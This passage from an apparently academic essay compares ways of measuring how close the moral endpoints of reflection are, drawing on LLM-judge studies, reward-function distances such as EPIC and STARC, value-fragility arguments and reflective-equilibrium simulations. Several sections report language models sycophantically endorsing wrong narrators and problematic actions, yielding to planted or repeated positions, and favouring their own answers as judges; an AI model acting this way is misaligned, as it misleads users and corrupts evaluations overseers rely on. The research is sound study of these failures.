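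Jain and colleagues' own correction estimates these rates from feedback that people have labelled. It reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. They assume that a judge is equally agreeable towards every source, which they admit is a strong assumption. It seems especially doubtful for moral conclusions, because a judge will probably reject "nurses should lie for fun" more readily than a plausible conclusion that conflicts with its values. The decoys therefore need to be about as plausible as the real conclusions.

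Decoys must also be wrong by the judge's standards, which may differ from the researcher's. One method is to ask the endpoint which of its verdicts it considers binding, and reverse those. If A thinks the village must share its water equally, then "the village must leave the wells to their owners" is a decoy for A. The nurse cases provide no decoys for A, because A permits both choices. An endpoint that considers nothing binding has no decoys, and its acceptance is not worth counting.

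Another source of decoys is conduct that most people condemn. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on forum posts whose narrators other people had judged to be in the wrong. The models cleared the narrator in 42% of cases on average, with a range from 18% to 65%. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), models endorsed an average of 47% of a wide range of problematic actions. Such decoys are easy to collect but harder to interpret, because an endpoint may have departed from common opinion for good reasons.

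The judge should also see decoys and real conclusions in an equally neutral tone, with no speaker attached. According to *SyPS* (2026), a model's readiness to affirm someone can change with cues such as confidence or distress, even if the situation is the same.

### How far models will move towards another view

An endpoint that agreed with everything would accept distant views as readily as nearby ones. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether language models behave like this. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, to be answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). For most models they could read the probability of each answer directly, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they estimated it from 20 repeated answers. They then presented each dilemma again, with a reminder of the model's earlier answer and an argument for a position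 on the other side of the scale, one to six points away.

When an argument recommended a position one or two points away, the models' average answer closed 30% to 50% of the gap. At four points or more, it closed only 7% to 24%, and the models gave hardly any probability to the exact position recommended. This drop came at a distance of roughly 2.3 to 3.6 points in older or smaller models and 4 to 4.6 points in newer ones, though Wang and Koch could locate it precisely in only five of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, moving most at four points.

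Distant positions might have had worse arguments. To check this, Wang and Koch had another model rate all the arguments without giving it the distances, and adjusting for the ratings barely changed the result. Distance also overlaps with conviction, because a position can be six points away only if the model started at an extreme. They included extremity in their regressions, which should help, but distance and conviction are hard to separate completely.

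Moving towards a view is different from accepting it, since someone may consider a position permissible without moving towards it, or shift a little under pressure and still reject it. But the result suggests that models don't treat all views alike, and that a cutoff like the one in the nurse example is realistic. It also shows that an argument can change the endpoint meant to judge it. If a researcher shows A the reasoning behind B's conclusions, she may end up measuring how persuasive B is. To avoid this, she can put each conclusion to a fresh copy of A, first without the reasoning and then with it, and report both acceptance rates.

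The models' answers also depended on whose view a position was said to be. In a second experiment, Wang and Koch picked a position that the model had not favoured and attributed it to the model's own earlier answer, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred the planted position in 91% of trials when it was attributed to its own earlier answer, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The five newer models also preferred the position more often when it was presented as "your answer" than as another AI's, but the gap was only 5 to 27 percentage points. After the models had adopted a planted position, Wang and Koch argued for the models' original position. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of trials, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%.

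### Who should judge

If closeness consists in mutual acceptance, the endpoint itself is the natural judge. The trouble is that language models tend to favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. To avoid mistaking good answers for bias, the researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

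self-preference = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from its own author)

On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The figure was positive for every model, from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average by 0.09, so hiding names does little to prevent self-preference. Models may favour a familiar style or familiar standards even when they don't recognise their own answers.

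Only some of this self-preference is bias here. An endpoint ought to prefer conclusions that follow from its own values, and a model's standards for a good medical answer are a bit like values. A preference for its own phrasing is bias, because it would make two runs of the same model look closer than they are. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates self-preference from quality by comparing a judge's scores with gold judgments, which stand in for an answer's quality. Moral reflection has no agreed gold judgments, but a researcher can reduce the influence of style by putting every conclusion into the same short form, such as "the nurse may lie", and checking that its meaning hasn't changed.

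The way we measure self-preference also matters. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. It could be a strict marker that still favors its own work. An endorsement rate is more like a score than a ranking, so a strict endpoint may accept few conclusions from anyone. We can account for this by also measuring a(x, x), the share of its own conclusions that endpoint x accepts when their source is hidden. If A accepts only 90% of its own conclusions, then accepting 85% of B's is a sign of closeness. A standard correction won't work because judges differ too much. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on one dataset ranged from −38% to +90%, where negative values mean that models underrated their own answers.

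Another reflection run can serve as the judge if the question is what someone with a similar starting point would accept. But if it uses the same model, it will probably have the same style preferences. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own developer's models by 1.27 positions, although this average includes the judge's own answers.

A third model has no conclusions of its own in the comparison, but it can only predict what A would accept, or judge by what it would accept itself. It also makes mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of two answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, and 32% of a much smaller judge's.

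Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as they tend to. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their votes, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 82%. If the judges are agreeable, letting a minority reject a conclusion works better than requiring a majority. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 models caught 19% of the invalid feedback, and that requiring only four rejections raised this to 31%. Judges should also vote before they see each other's answers. When Wang and Koch confronted each model with three copies of itself that all opposed its answer, the five more capable models gave way in 41.5% of trials and the two less capable ones in 91.5%.

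Human judges are slower and more expensive, and they disagree too. In a check by Klem and Peters, two people rated 100 responses for three kinds of excessive deference to the user. They agreed with each other on 74% to 83% of responses, depending on the kind, while GPT-4o agreed with either of them on only 59% to 70%. For human reflection, the people who reflected are the obvious judges, and the main difficulty is that they may accept each other's conclusions out of politeness.

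### Statements that both sides accept

People who disagree can look for a statement they all accept instead of judging each other's conclusions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a system for finding such statements. One language model drafts group statements from the participants' written opinions, another predicts how strongly people will endorse each draft, and the system uses the participants' criticisms to make a revision. The study had 5,734 participants, who preferred these statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred them at just over 56%. Groups that used the system were less divided afterwards, but groups that only shared their opinions were not.

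This is good evidence that people who disagree can often endorse the same text, but weak evidence that their values were close to begin with. Part of the agreement arose because participants changed their minds during the procedure. People can also accept a common statement while rejecting each other's conclusions, as in the nurse example, where the people at 1 and 5 both accept a statement at 3. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* draws on several critics of the approach to argue that endorsement alone is not enough to measure deliberation, because participants must also be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them.

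A single statement can also hide how a group divides. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two alternatives: grouping people by how they vote on each other's opinions, and selecting several statements that represent the range of opinion in proportion. The second suggests comparing many endpoints at once by finding the smallest number of statements such that each endpoint accepts at least one. Endpoints at 1, 3 and 5 need one statement, and adding an endpoint at 7 requires a second. The statements have to be specific enough to settle the probe dilemmas, since everyone would accept a vague one, such as that nurses should treat the dying with compassion.

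## Fifth view: endpoints are close when little is lost by following the other

On the fifth view, a disagreement matters in proportion to how much is at stake. Before we let someone else decide for us, we usually want to know how much worse things will go, by our own standards, than if we had decided ourselves. We can't learn this by counting differing verdicts, because a count gives a trivial disagreement the same weight as one about someone's whole life.

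In the invented example, each lie to a dying patient affects a few hours of one person's life, while the daughter's choice about the family business will shape decades of hers. Suppose we therefore give the dilemma between liberty and loyalty a stake of 20 and each of the other seven a stake of 1. The stake-weighted distance is

d(x, y) = (total stake of the dilemmas on which x and y differ) / (total stake of all the dilemmas)

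| Pair | Unweighted distance | Stake-weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/27 ≈ 0.15 |
| A and C | 1/8 = 0.125 | 20/27 ≈ 0.74 |
| B and C | 5/8 = 0.625 | 24/27 ≈ 0.89 |

A is now much closer to B than to C, whereas the unweighted count put A closer to C. A stake of 20 has the same effect as listing the dilemma 20 times, so a hospital choosing an adviser, for example, can weight each kind of case by how often it arises times how much depends on it.

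This version assumes that everyone agrees on the stakes. If each lie is ten times as serious under B as under A, then A loses 4/27 of what is at stake by following B, but B loses 40/63, or about 0.63, by following A. The loss from following another value system, measured by one's own, is called regret, and it can differ depending on which system is followed.

### Different formulas, same choices

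Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, have worked out how to measure such losses. A reward function describes the agent's goal by assigning a number R(s, a, s′) to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value J(π) is the expected total reward from following it, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1.

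Two reward functions can look very different and still rank all policies in the same order. In a given environment, this happens exactly when they differ only by some combination of three changes.

- Scaling: multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping: adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state. This works like a deposit that a traveller receives on entering a town and repays on leaving it. The deposits cancel out along any route, except for the one at the starting point.
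- Redistribution: moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its expected reward. If a coin toss follows, 10 for heads and 0 for tails is the same as 5 either way.

Subtracting one formula from the other is therefore a poor measure of how differently agents following them would act. To illustrate the problem and the remedy with a single decision, suppose three endpoints rate three ways to share a village's water.

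| Endpoint | Equal shares | Shares by need | Auction | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 6 | 2 | (4, 0, −4) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |
| F | 105 | 103 | 101 | (2, 0, −2) | (0.71, 0, −0.71) |
| G | 10 | 2 | 6 | (4, −4, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |

The Euclidean distance between the raw ratings is about 168 for E and F but 5.7 for E and G. Yet E and F would make the same choice every time, even between gambles. Subtracting the mean removes elevation and dividing by the length removes scatter, neither of which can affect any choice here. Only shape is left. The distance is then 0 between E and F and 1 between E and G, out of a maximum of 2.

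### EPIC, DARD and STARC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to decisions with many steps. Until then, researchers had usually compared reward functions by training an agent on one and scoring its behaviour with the other. This method takes a lot of computation and can miss differences. For example, an agent trained on G's values would choose equal shares, as E wants, and nobody would notice the difference until equal shares became impossible and the agent held an auction.

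Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), works directly on the functions. It first replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E stands for the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If someone has shaped R with a potential Φ, the added terms cancel and C(R) stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The correlation ignores scale, so no separate step is needed for that.

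EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen, which is a serious problem for a reward function learned from data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contain nothing like teleporting, so the learned reward for it is arbitrary. Their measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average over steps that could plausibly follow from the current one. In two simulated tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did.

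Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a whole family of measures with three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide by a measure of the function's size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One option they suggest for the first step is a method called VAL. It takes any fixed policy π, calculates the expected value V(s) of following π from each state s, and replaces the reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

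### Bounding the loss

If an agent follows policy π₂ instead of π₁, its regret under R₁ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse and colleagues divide this by the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can achieve under R₁. A loss of 5 is trivial if that gap is 1,000 but close to the maximum if it is 6.

They then consider the worst case over every pair of policies for which π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under R₂. For E and G, the worst case is replacing a coin toss between equal shares and shares by need with an auction. Both score 6 under G, but the coin toss scores 8 under E and the auction scores 2. The loss under E is therefore 6 out of a possible 8, or 0.75.

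A distance d bounds regret from above if some constant U guarantees that

worst-case regret ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂)

for every pair of reward functions, and it bounds regret from below if some positive constant L guarantees that

worst-case regret ≥ L · d(R₁, R₂)

An upper bound on the loss ensures that little can be lost when the distance is small. With a lower bound, a large distance means that a lot would be lost on some choice, so it is not a false alarm.

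| Measure | What it removes | Depends on the environment? | Proven bounds on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | shaping, scale | no | upper, but relative to the size of the reward function |
| DARD | shaping, scale | yes | none |
| STARC | shaping, redistribution, scale | yes | upper and lower |

Skalse and colleagues consider EPIC's upper bound too weak, because a reward function can contain huge numbers even when the best and worst policies achieve nearly the same total. A loss that is small relative to those numbers may then be the whole difference between the best and worst policies. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can provide a lower bound for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, the agent loses nothing by any choice, however different the values are. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment first.

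If two measures d₁ and d₂ have both bounds, there are positive constants ℓ and u such that d₂ always lies between ℓ · d₁ and u · d₁. All STARC measures therefore give zero distance to the same pairs, and if the distance shrinks towards zero under one measure, it does so under the rest. But they can differ on which of two pairs is closer. With ℓ = 1/2 and u = 2, pairs at distances 0.1 and 0.3 under one measure could be at 0.2 and 0.15 under another.

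Skalse and colleagues also tested how well different measures track regret. They generated random decision problems with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions. They calculated regret only for the policies best under each function. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for the VAL-based measure that calculates size and distance as they do. Another way of calculating size and distance raised the VAL figure to 0.873, while one combination lowered EPIC's to 0.052. The improvement over EPIC and DARD seems real, but random reward functions are unlikely to resemble moral values, which probably agree on a great deal.

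Estimating the distances can also introduce large errors. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself, which should be at distance 0, and got about 0.90. The estimated distance to a function that also rewarded reaching a second target was 1.26. The estimates ranked the two functions correctly, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have wrongly concluded that the shaped version was not equivalent to the original.

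### Later measures

More recent work has mostly tried to make such comparisons practical. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider cases where a researcher has seen only a few of the possible steps. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400. They adjust EPIC's averages for this limited coverage, and object to the VAL method because calculating V can take nearly as much work as training an agent. In their experiments, the new distance better recognised when two inferred reward functions came from the same agent. A measure of endpoints should likewise recognise when two endpoints came from reruns with identical starting values.

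*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* takes another approach, and its measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 2025), compares how two reward functions, or a person and a reward function, order possible courses of events. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes it as

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs they put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite order, and X₀ and Y₀ are the numbers of pairs that only one or only the other considers tied. Without ties, this is 1 minus twice the Kendall distance, so it needs no numerical ratings from the person but ignores how much each reversal costs.

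Researchers who train language models also use regret. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a learned reward function should be judged by the value of the behaviour it leads to, not only by how accurately it predicts ratings. Training moves a model towards responses that the function scores highly, and those may be the very responses it scores wrongly.

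### Small differences pursued without limit

Regret depends on which options are available. E and G lose nothing by following each other as long as equal shares are possible. Some philosophers worry about the reverse case, in which two value systems agree on nearly every choice that people face today but would lead to very different outcomes if their followers had the power to bring them about.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single human value can make the future worthless. He claims this of more than one value, but not of every value. In his first example, a mind that shared all our values except the wish to avoid boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery, but not about discovering anything, might settle for the feeling. A third might make real discoveries with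 nobody there to enjoy them.

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses "value fragility" for the more general claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. This is separate from whether reflection magnifies small differences. Two reflection runs could end with almost the same statement of values, and the two statements could still favour very different futures.

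In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith gives the main argument roughly as follows. Two similar value systems give similar ratings to familiar options, but the similarity may break down in the much larger space of options that a powerful optimiser searches. If it does, the best option by one system will be no better than a random one by the other, and most random arrangements of matter are worth nothing to anyone. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and says we would need to know much more about when and why the similarity breaks down.

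Suppose one endpoint values both happiness and variety, another values only happiness, and each has ten units of resources to divide between happiness (h) and variety (v). The second will choose h = 10 and v = 0. How much the first loses by following that choice depends on how it combines its two values.

| Value to the first endpoint | Best it can do | Value of the second endpoint's choice | Share lost |
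|---|---|---|---|
| h × v | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| √h + √v | 4.47 | 3.16 | 29% |
| h + v | 10 | 10 | 0% |

If variety is fixed at five units and only happiness can change, the two endpoints agree on every choice in all three rows. We therefore can't tell which row we are in from their agreement on ordinary decisions. Yudkowsky's examples belong in the first row, where each value is worthless without the other.

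Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's objection that these examples are very specific kinds of slight difference. An endpoint that cared a little less about variety might divide the units six to four. Even in the first row, the other endpoint would then get 24 instead of 25, a loss of 4%.

If two endpoints' ratings of every possible outcome are within ε of each other, following one loses at most 2ε by the other's ratings. This is because the second endpoint may rate the chosen outcome up to ε lower than the first does, and a rejected outcome up to ε higher. The bound holds however powerful the optimiser is. So fragility requires a large disagreement about some possible outcomes, even if the two value systems differ by only a few words. For example, leaving variety out of a statement of values changes little of the statement, but it greatly changes how one rates a monotonous world.

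*On the fragility of values* similarly concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out completely, and fragile mainly in how we first define them. A commenter in the same discussion adds that the world can produce a lot of something nobody is trying to maximise, such as carbon dioxide. So leaving a value out of the goal doesn't always remove the valued thing from the result.

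Carlsmith also asks whether the argument for fragility applies between people, since nothing in it is specific to machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. Both would treat a patient's pain, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. People might agree about these things after reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still expects that many people with such power would create futures far better than worthless.

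I think the dispute is a reason to report regret for a stated range of options, with separate figures for ordinary and extreme decisions. Two endpoints could be close when used to advise a hospital and very far apart when used to plan the distant future. We couldn't calculate the second distance from the hospital cases alone.

### What moral endpoints may lack

Calculating regret requires numerical strengths of preference, and our three endpoints' rankings don't include them. One way to find them is to offer gambles. If A would accept at most a one-in-twenty chance of the wrong decision about the daughter to avoid a certain wrong decision about one patient, then A treats the wrong decision about the daughter as 20 times as bad.

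Some people would refuse to answer, and may be right to. Someone who thinks lying is always forbidden may not accept that any chance of another wrong could make up for a lie. We could record an enormous stake for every lie, but then any disagreement about lying would push the distance close to 1, regardless of how the two systems compared on everything else.

Inferring the strengths from choices is no easier. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and that any inference also relies on a model of how people turn their preferences into actions. All such models are wrong to some extent. If several sets of strengths fit the choices, we can calculate the regret under each and report the range. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement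 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does something similar for language models by comparing a policy with the best one available under each plausible reward function.

Even precise strengths don't provide a common scale. Gambles determine an endpoint's ratings only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, which is why E and F counted as identical. If A loses 4 of its units by following B, and B loses 40 of its own by following A, we can't conclude that B loses more.

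Dividing by the gap between the best and worst options, as STARC does with policies, puts both losses between 0 and 1. But this assumes that the gap matters equally to everyone, including someone who barely cares which option is chosen. The result also depends on what counts as the worst option. Suppose the two endpoints that value welfare and honesty at 51 to 49 and at 49 to 51 must each put all their effort into one or the other. By its own standards, the first can achieve 51, but gets 49 if it follows the second. If these are the only two options, its loss is 2 out of a possible 2, or 100%. If doing nothing is also an option, with a value of 0, its loss is 2 out of 51, or about 4%.

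Some comparisons don't require a common scale. We can compare what A would lose by following B with what it would lose by following C, because both losses are in A's units. We can therefore rank any number of endpoints by their distance from A, measured by A's losses. But we need a common scale to combine A's loss with B's into a single distance, or to say that A and B are closer to each other than C and D are.

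## Does the choice of measure change the answer?

The choice of measure changes the answer for the invented endpoints. The table below gives figures from all five views on a scale from 0 to 1. The acceptance figures need further assumptions because we have only specified what A and B accept. We assume that C, like A, prefers that the nurse lie but would permit either choice. We also assume that A and B think the daughter must be free to leave the family business, while C thinks she must stay.

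| View | Measure | A–B | A–C | B–C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Hamming distance, original list | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | C |
| Verdicts | Hamming distance, family disputes | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | B |
| Priorities | Kendall distance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | tie |
| Priorities | 1 minus rank-biased overlap (p = 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | C |
| Statements | Unmatched claims, four claims each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | tie |
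| Acceptance | Share of conclusions rejected, averaged over both directions | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | C |
| Acceptance | Share of cases with no conclusion acceptable to both | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | B |
| Loss | Stake-weighted distance | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.89 | B |

Three measures put C closer to A, three put B closer, and two give a tie. Choosing a view doesn't determine the answer either, since the two measures of verdicts give different results, and so do the two measures of acceptance.

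### When the measures have to agree

In every row, B and C are at least as far apart as either of the other pairs, because they disagree about everything that A and B disagree about (welfare and honesty) and everything that A and C disagree about (liberty and loyalty). The same is true for any measure that adds up disagreements using non-negative weights. A disagrees with B and C about different values, so whether A is further from B or from C depends on the weights.

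If two people settle some of their disagreements during reflection and acquire no new ones, they have come closer by every measure that adds up weighted disagreements. If they settle some and acquire others, whether they have come closer depends on the weights. A researcher can therefore list the disagreements before and after reflection and check whether one list contains the other. If it does, the choice of weights matters little. This shortcut doesn't work for correlations or for the cosine similarity of embeddings, because they don't add up disagreements.

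Reflection on a large subject will probably settle some disagreements and create others. Simulations provide the best evidence so far of how often the measures then conflict, because the researcher knows exactly what each agent accepts and can apply several measures to thousands of endpoints.

### How the simulated agents reflect

In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, an agent adjusts the sentences she accepts (her commitments) and her set of principles (her theory) in turn to improve a total score,

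Z = α_A · A + α_S · S + α_F · F

where the three weights add up to 1. Each term measures one of her aims. With n sentences in the pool, not counting negations separately, they are as follows.

- Account, A = 1 − (a/n)², measures how well the theory fits the commitments. To get a, we add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the agent has no commitment.
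- Systematicity, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², rewards a theory for implying a lot from few principles. Here p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves.
- Faithfulness, F = 1 − (f/n)², measures how much of her starting point she has kept. We add 1 to f for each initial commitment that she has reversed or dropped. New commitments cost nothing.

These formulas explain why the agent in the trolley example gave up her verdict that a bystander may divert the trolley. She could either adopt the single principle against killing one to save five, or keep her three verdicts, treat each as a principle of its own, and reject the general principle. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for account, systematicity and faithfulness, the scores are:

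| Outcome | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, one verdict reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Three principles, all verdicts kept | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |

Keeping her verdicts would beat reversing one only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity. So two agents who start with the same values can reach different verdicts because one cares more than the other about having a simple theory.

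A run ends in a full equilibrium if the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else, and no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher.

### Three measures applied to the same simulations

Freivogel used this model to test the complaint that reflective equilibrium fails to lead people to agree. The simulations used 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and between five and eight arguments connecting them. On each topic, two agents started from different random commitments, which gives 26,000 starting points. Freivogel considered only runs that ended in full equilibria, reasoning that disagreement among inferior results would be no objection to the method. Of the starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 3,181 of those (23%) led to more than one because of random tie-breaks.

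The strictest measure is whether two agents have the same equilibrium. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, 648 (27%) met this standard.

The second measure is compatibility. Two sets of commitments are compatible if an agent could accept every commitment in both without contradiction, given the arguments that connect the sentences. This time, Freivogel also included agents with several equilibria and compared every equilibrium of one agent with every equilibrium of the other, which gave 7,368 pairs of endpoints. The share of compatible pairs rose from 0.07 at the start to 0.31 at the end. Of the initially compatible pairs, 83% remained compatible, and 27% of the initially incompatible pairs became compatible.

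The third measure is similarity, which is 1 minus a Hamming distance adapted to allow for silence, where an agent neither accepts nor rejects a sentence. A sentence adds 2 to the distance if one agent accepts it and the other rejects it, 1 if only one of them takes a stance, and 0 otherwise. The total is divided by 2n so that the distance lies between 0 and 1. This distance is a metric because it is a scaled sum of absolute differences, with acceptance coded as 1, silence as 0 and rejection as −1. Over the same 7,368 pairs, mean similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Pairs that started more similar tended to end more similar, though pairs that started far apart gained slightly more.

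Whether reflection brought the agents together depends on the measure. Nearly three quarters of the pairs in the first comparison ended in different places, but the share of compatible pairs more than quadrupled, and the average distance shrank by about a fifth. A critic could accurately cite the first figure and a defender the second. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium promotes agreement to some extent but doesn't lead to a single result, and leaves open whether the agreement is sufficient.

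The figures for compatibility and similarity also give extra weight to agents with several equilibria. The 1,496 pairs of agents in which at least one had more than one equilibrium make up 38% of agent pairs but 67% of endpoint pairs. Averaging within each pair of agents first would have avoided this and might have changed the results somewhat.

### Differing and being incompatible

Freivogel takes the contrast between the second and third measures from the philosopher Folke Tersman. According to Tersman, two systems of belief differ if one contains something that the other doesn't. They are incompatible if one contains a belief that the other implies is false. Systems can differ more or less, but they are either compatible or not.

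How similar two endpoints are therefore doesn't settle whether they are compatible. Suppose two people agree on six of seven sentences and contradict each other on whether the nurse may lie. Their similarity is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86, but they are incompatible. Now suppose that in a second pair, one person has views only on the first three sentences and the other only on the last four. Their similarity is only 0.5, but they are compatible if no argument connects the two groups of sentences. If each pair had to run a hospital together, the second pair could combine their views, while the first would have to resolve their disagreement about what to tell dying patients.

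Freivogel's test is slightly stricter than Tersman's definition because it also counts conflicts that appear only when we combine several beliefs from each side. Suppose one person thinks that a doctor must see every patient today and that each visit takes an hour, while another thinks that there are ten patients and that no doctor may work more than nine hours. Neither person's beliefs contradict any single belief the other holds, but the four beliefs can't all be true. Comparing written statements one claim at a time would miss this conflict.

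Compatibility has two weaknesses that affect how we should interpret its rise. The first is that an inconsistent set of commitments is incompatible with everything, including itself. Suppose two agents both start out believing that a bystander may divert the trolley and that nobody may kill one person to save five. Their starting values are identical, so their similarity is 1, but they count as incompatible. If both then give up the same belief, they become compatible, even though their values were identical throughout. Freivogel points out that inconsistent starting sets explain why so few pairs were compatible at the start. Since every full equilibrium is consistent, some of the rise from 0.07 to 0.31 must come from agents removing inconsistencies from their own views rather than moving towards each other. Freivogel doesn't say how much, but we could find out by repeating the comparison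 with only those pairs in which both agents started from consistent commitments.

The other weakness is that people who take a stance on few sentences are compatible with almost everyone. The model may make this more common, because a theory with a single principle gets the maximum systematicity score even if it implies nothing else. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) examines "trivial" outcomes, in which an agent ends with one principle and one commitment, and considers other measures of systematicity because of shortcomings in the original. If many endpoints were like this, reflection would produce compatibility mainly by leaving people with fewer opinions. Similarity would rise too, since the measure counts it as agreement when neither person takes a stance on a sentence. Reporting how many sentences each person takes a stance on at the endpoint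 would show whether this happened.

### Changing the weights

Freivogel repeated the simulations with four other sets of weights. The starting figures vary because the comparison includes only agents that reach full equilibria, and which agents do so depends on the weights.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Identical at the end | Compatible, start to end | Mean similarity, start to end |
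|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.57 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.31 | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.54 to 0.55 |

All three measures rank the weights in the same order by how close the endpoints are, apart from ties in the middle rows. The first row is always at the top and the last row at the bottom. Any of the three would be enough to find which kind of reasoner ends up with the most agreement.

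The two measures differ much more on how far reflection itself brings agents together. In the fourth row, the share of compatible pairs more than doubles while mean similarity hardly changes. The first row has the largest gain in compatibility (0.39), but the third has the largest gain in similarity (0.11, against 0.08 for the first). These differences matter most for claims about convergence, because those are claims about change. For the fourth row, I would trust similarity more, because inconsistent starting sets can't inflate its gain in the same way.

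All five sets of weights favour account over faithfulness, so these agents give up their initial views fairly readily. Freivogel (2023) explains in *Virtuously Circular* that other weights rarely lead to full equilibria. In separate simulations, 74% of the best-scoring stopping points were full equilibria when account had more weight than faithfulness, compared with 13% otherwise. Agents who hold on to their starting views would presumably converge less. Freivogel and Cacean also found that the model's behaviour depends heavily on the weights and the number of sentences, so we shouldn't expect these figures to hold for larger subjects.

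### Counting different endpoints

Baumgaertner and Lassiter reach a much more pessimistic conclusion using a different model and measure. Their agents judge cases that have five features, each present or absent, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle, which they call a rule, consists of a central case and a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, an agent accepts the central case and the five cases that differ from it in one feature, and rejects the rest. With a tolerance of 0.4, she also accepts the ten cases that differ in two features.

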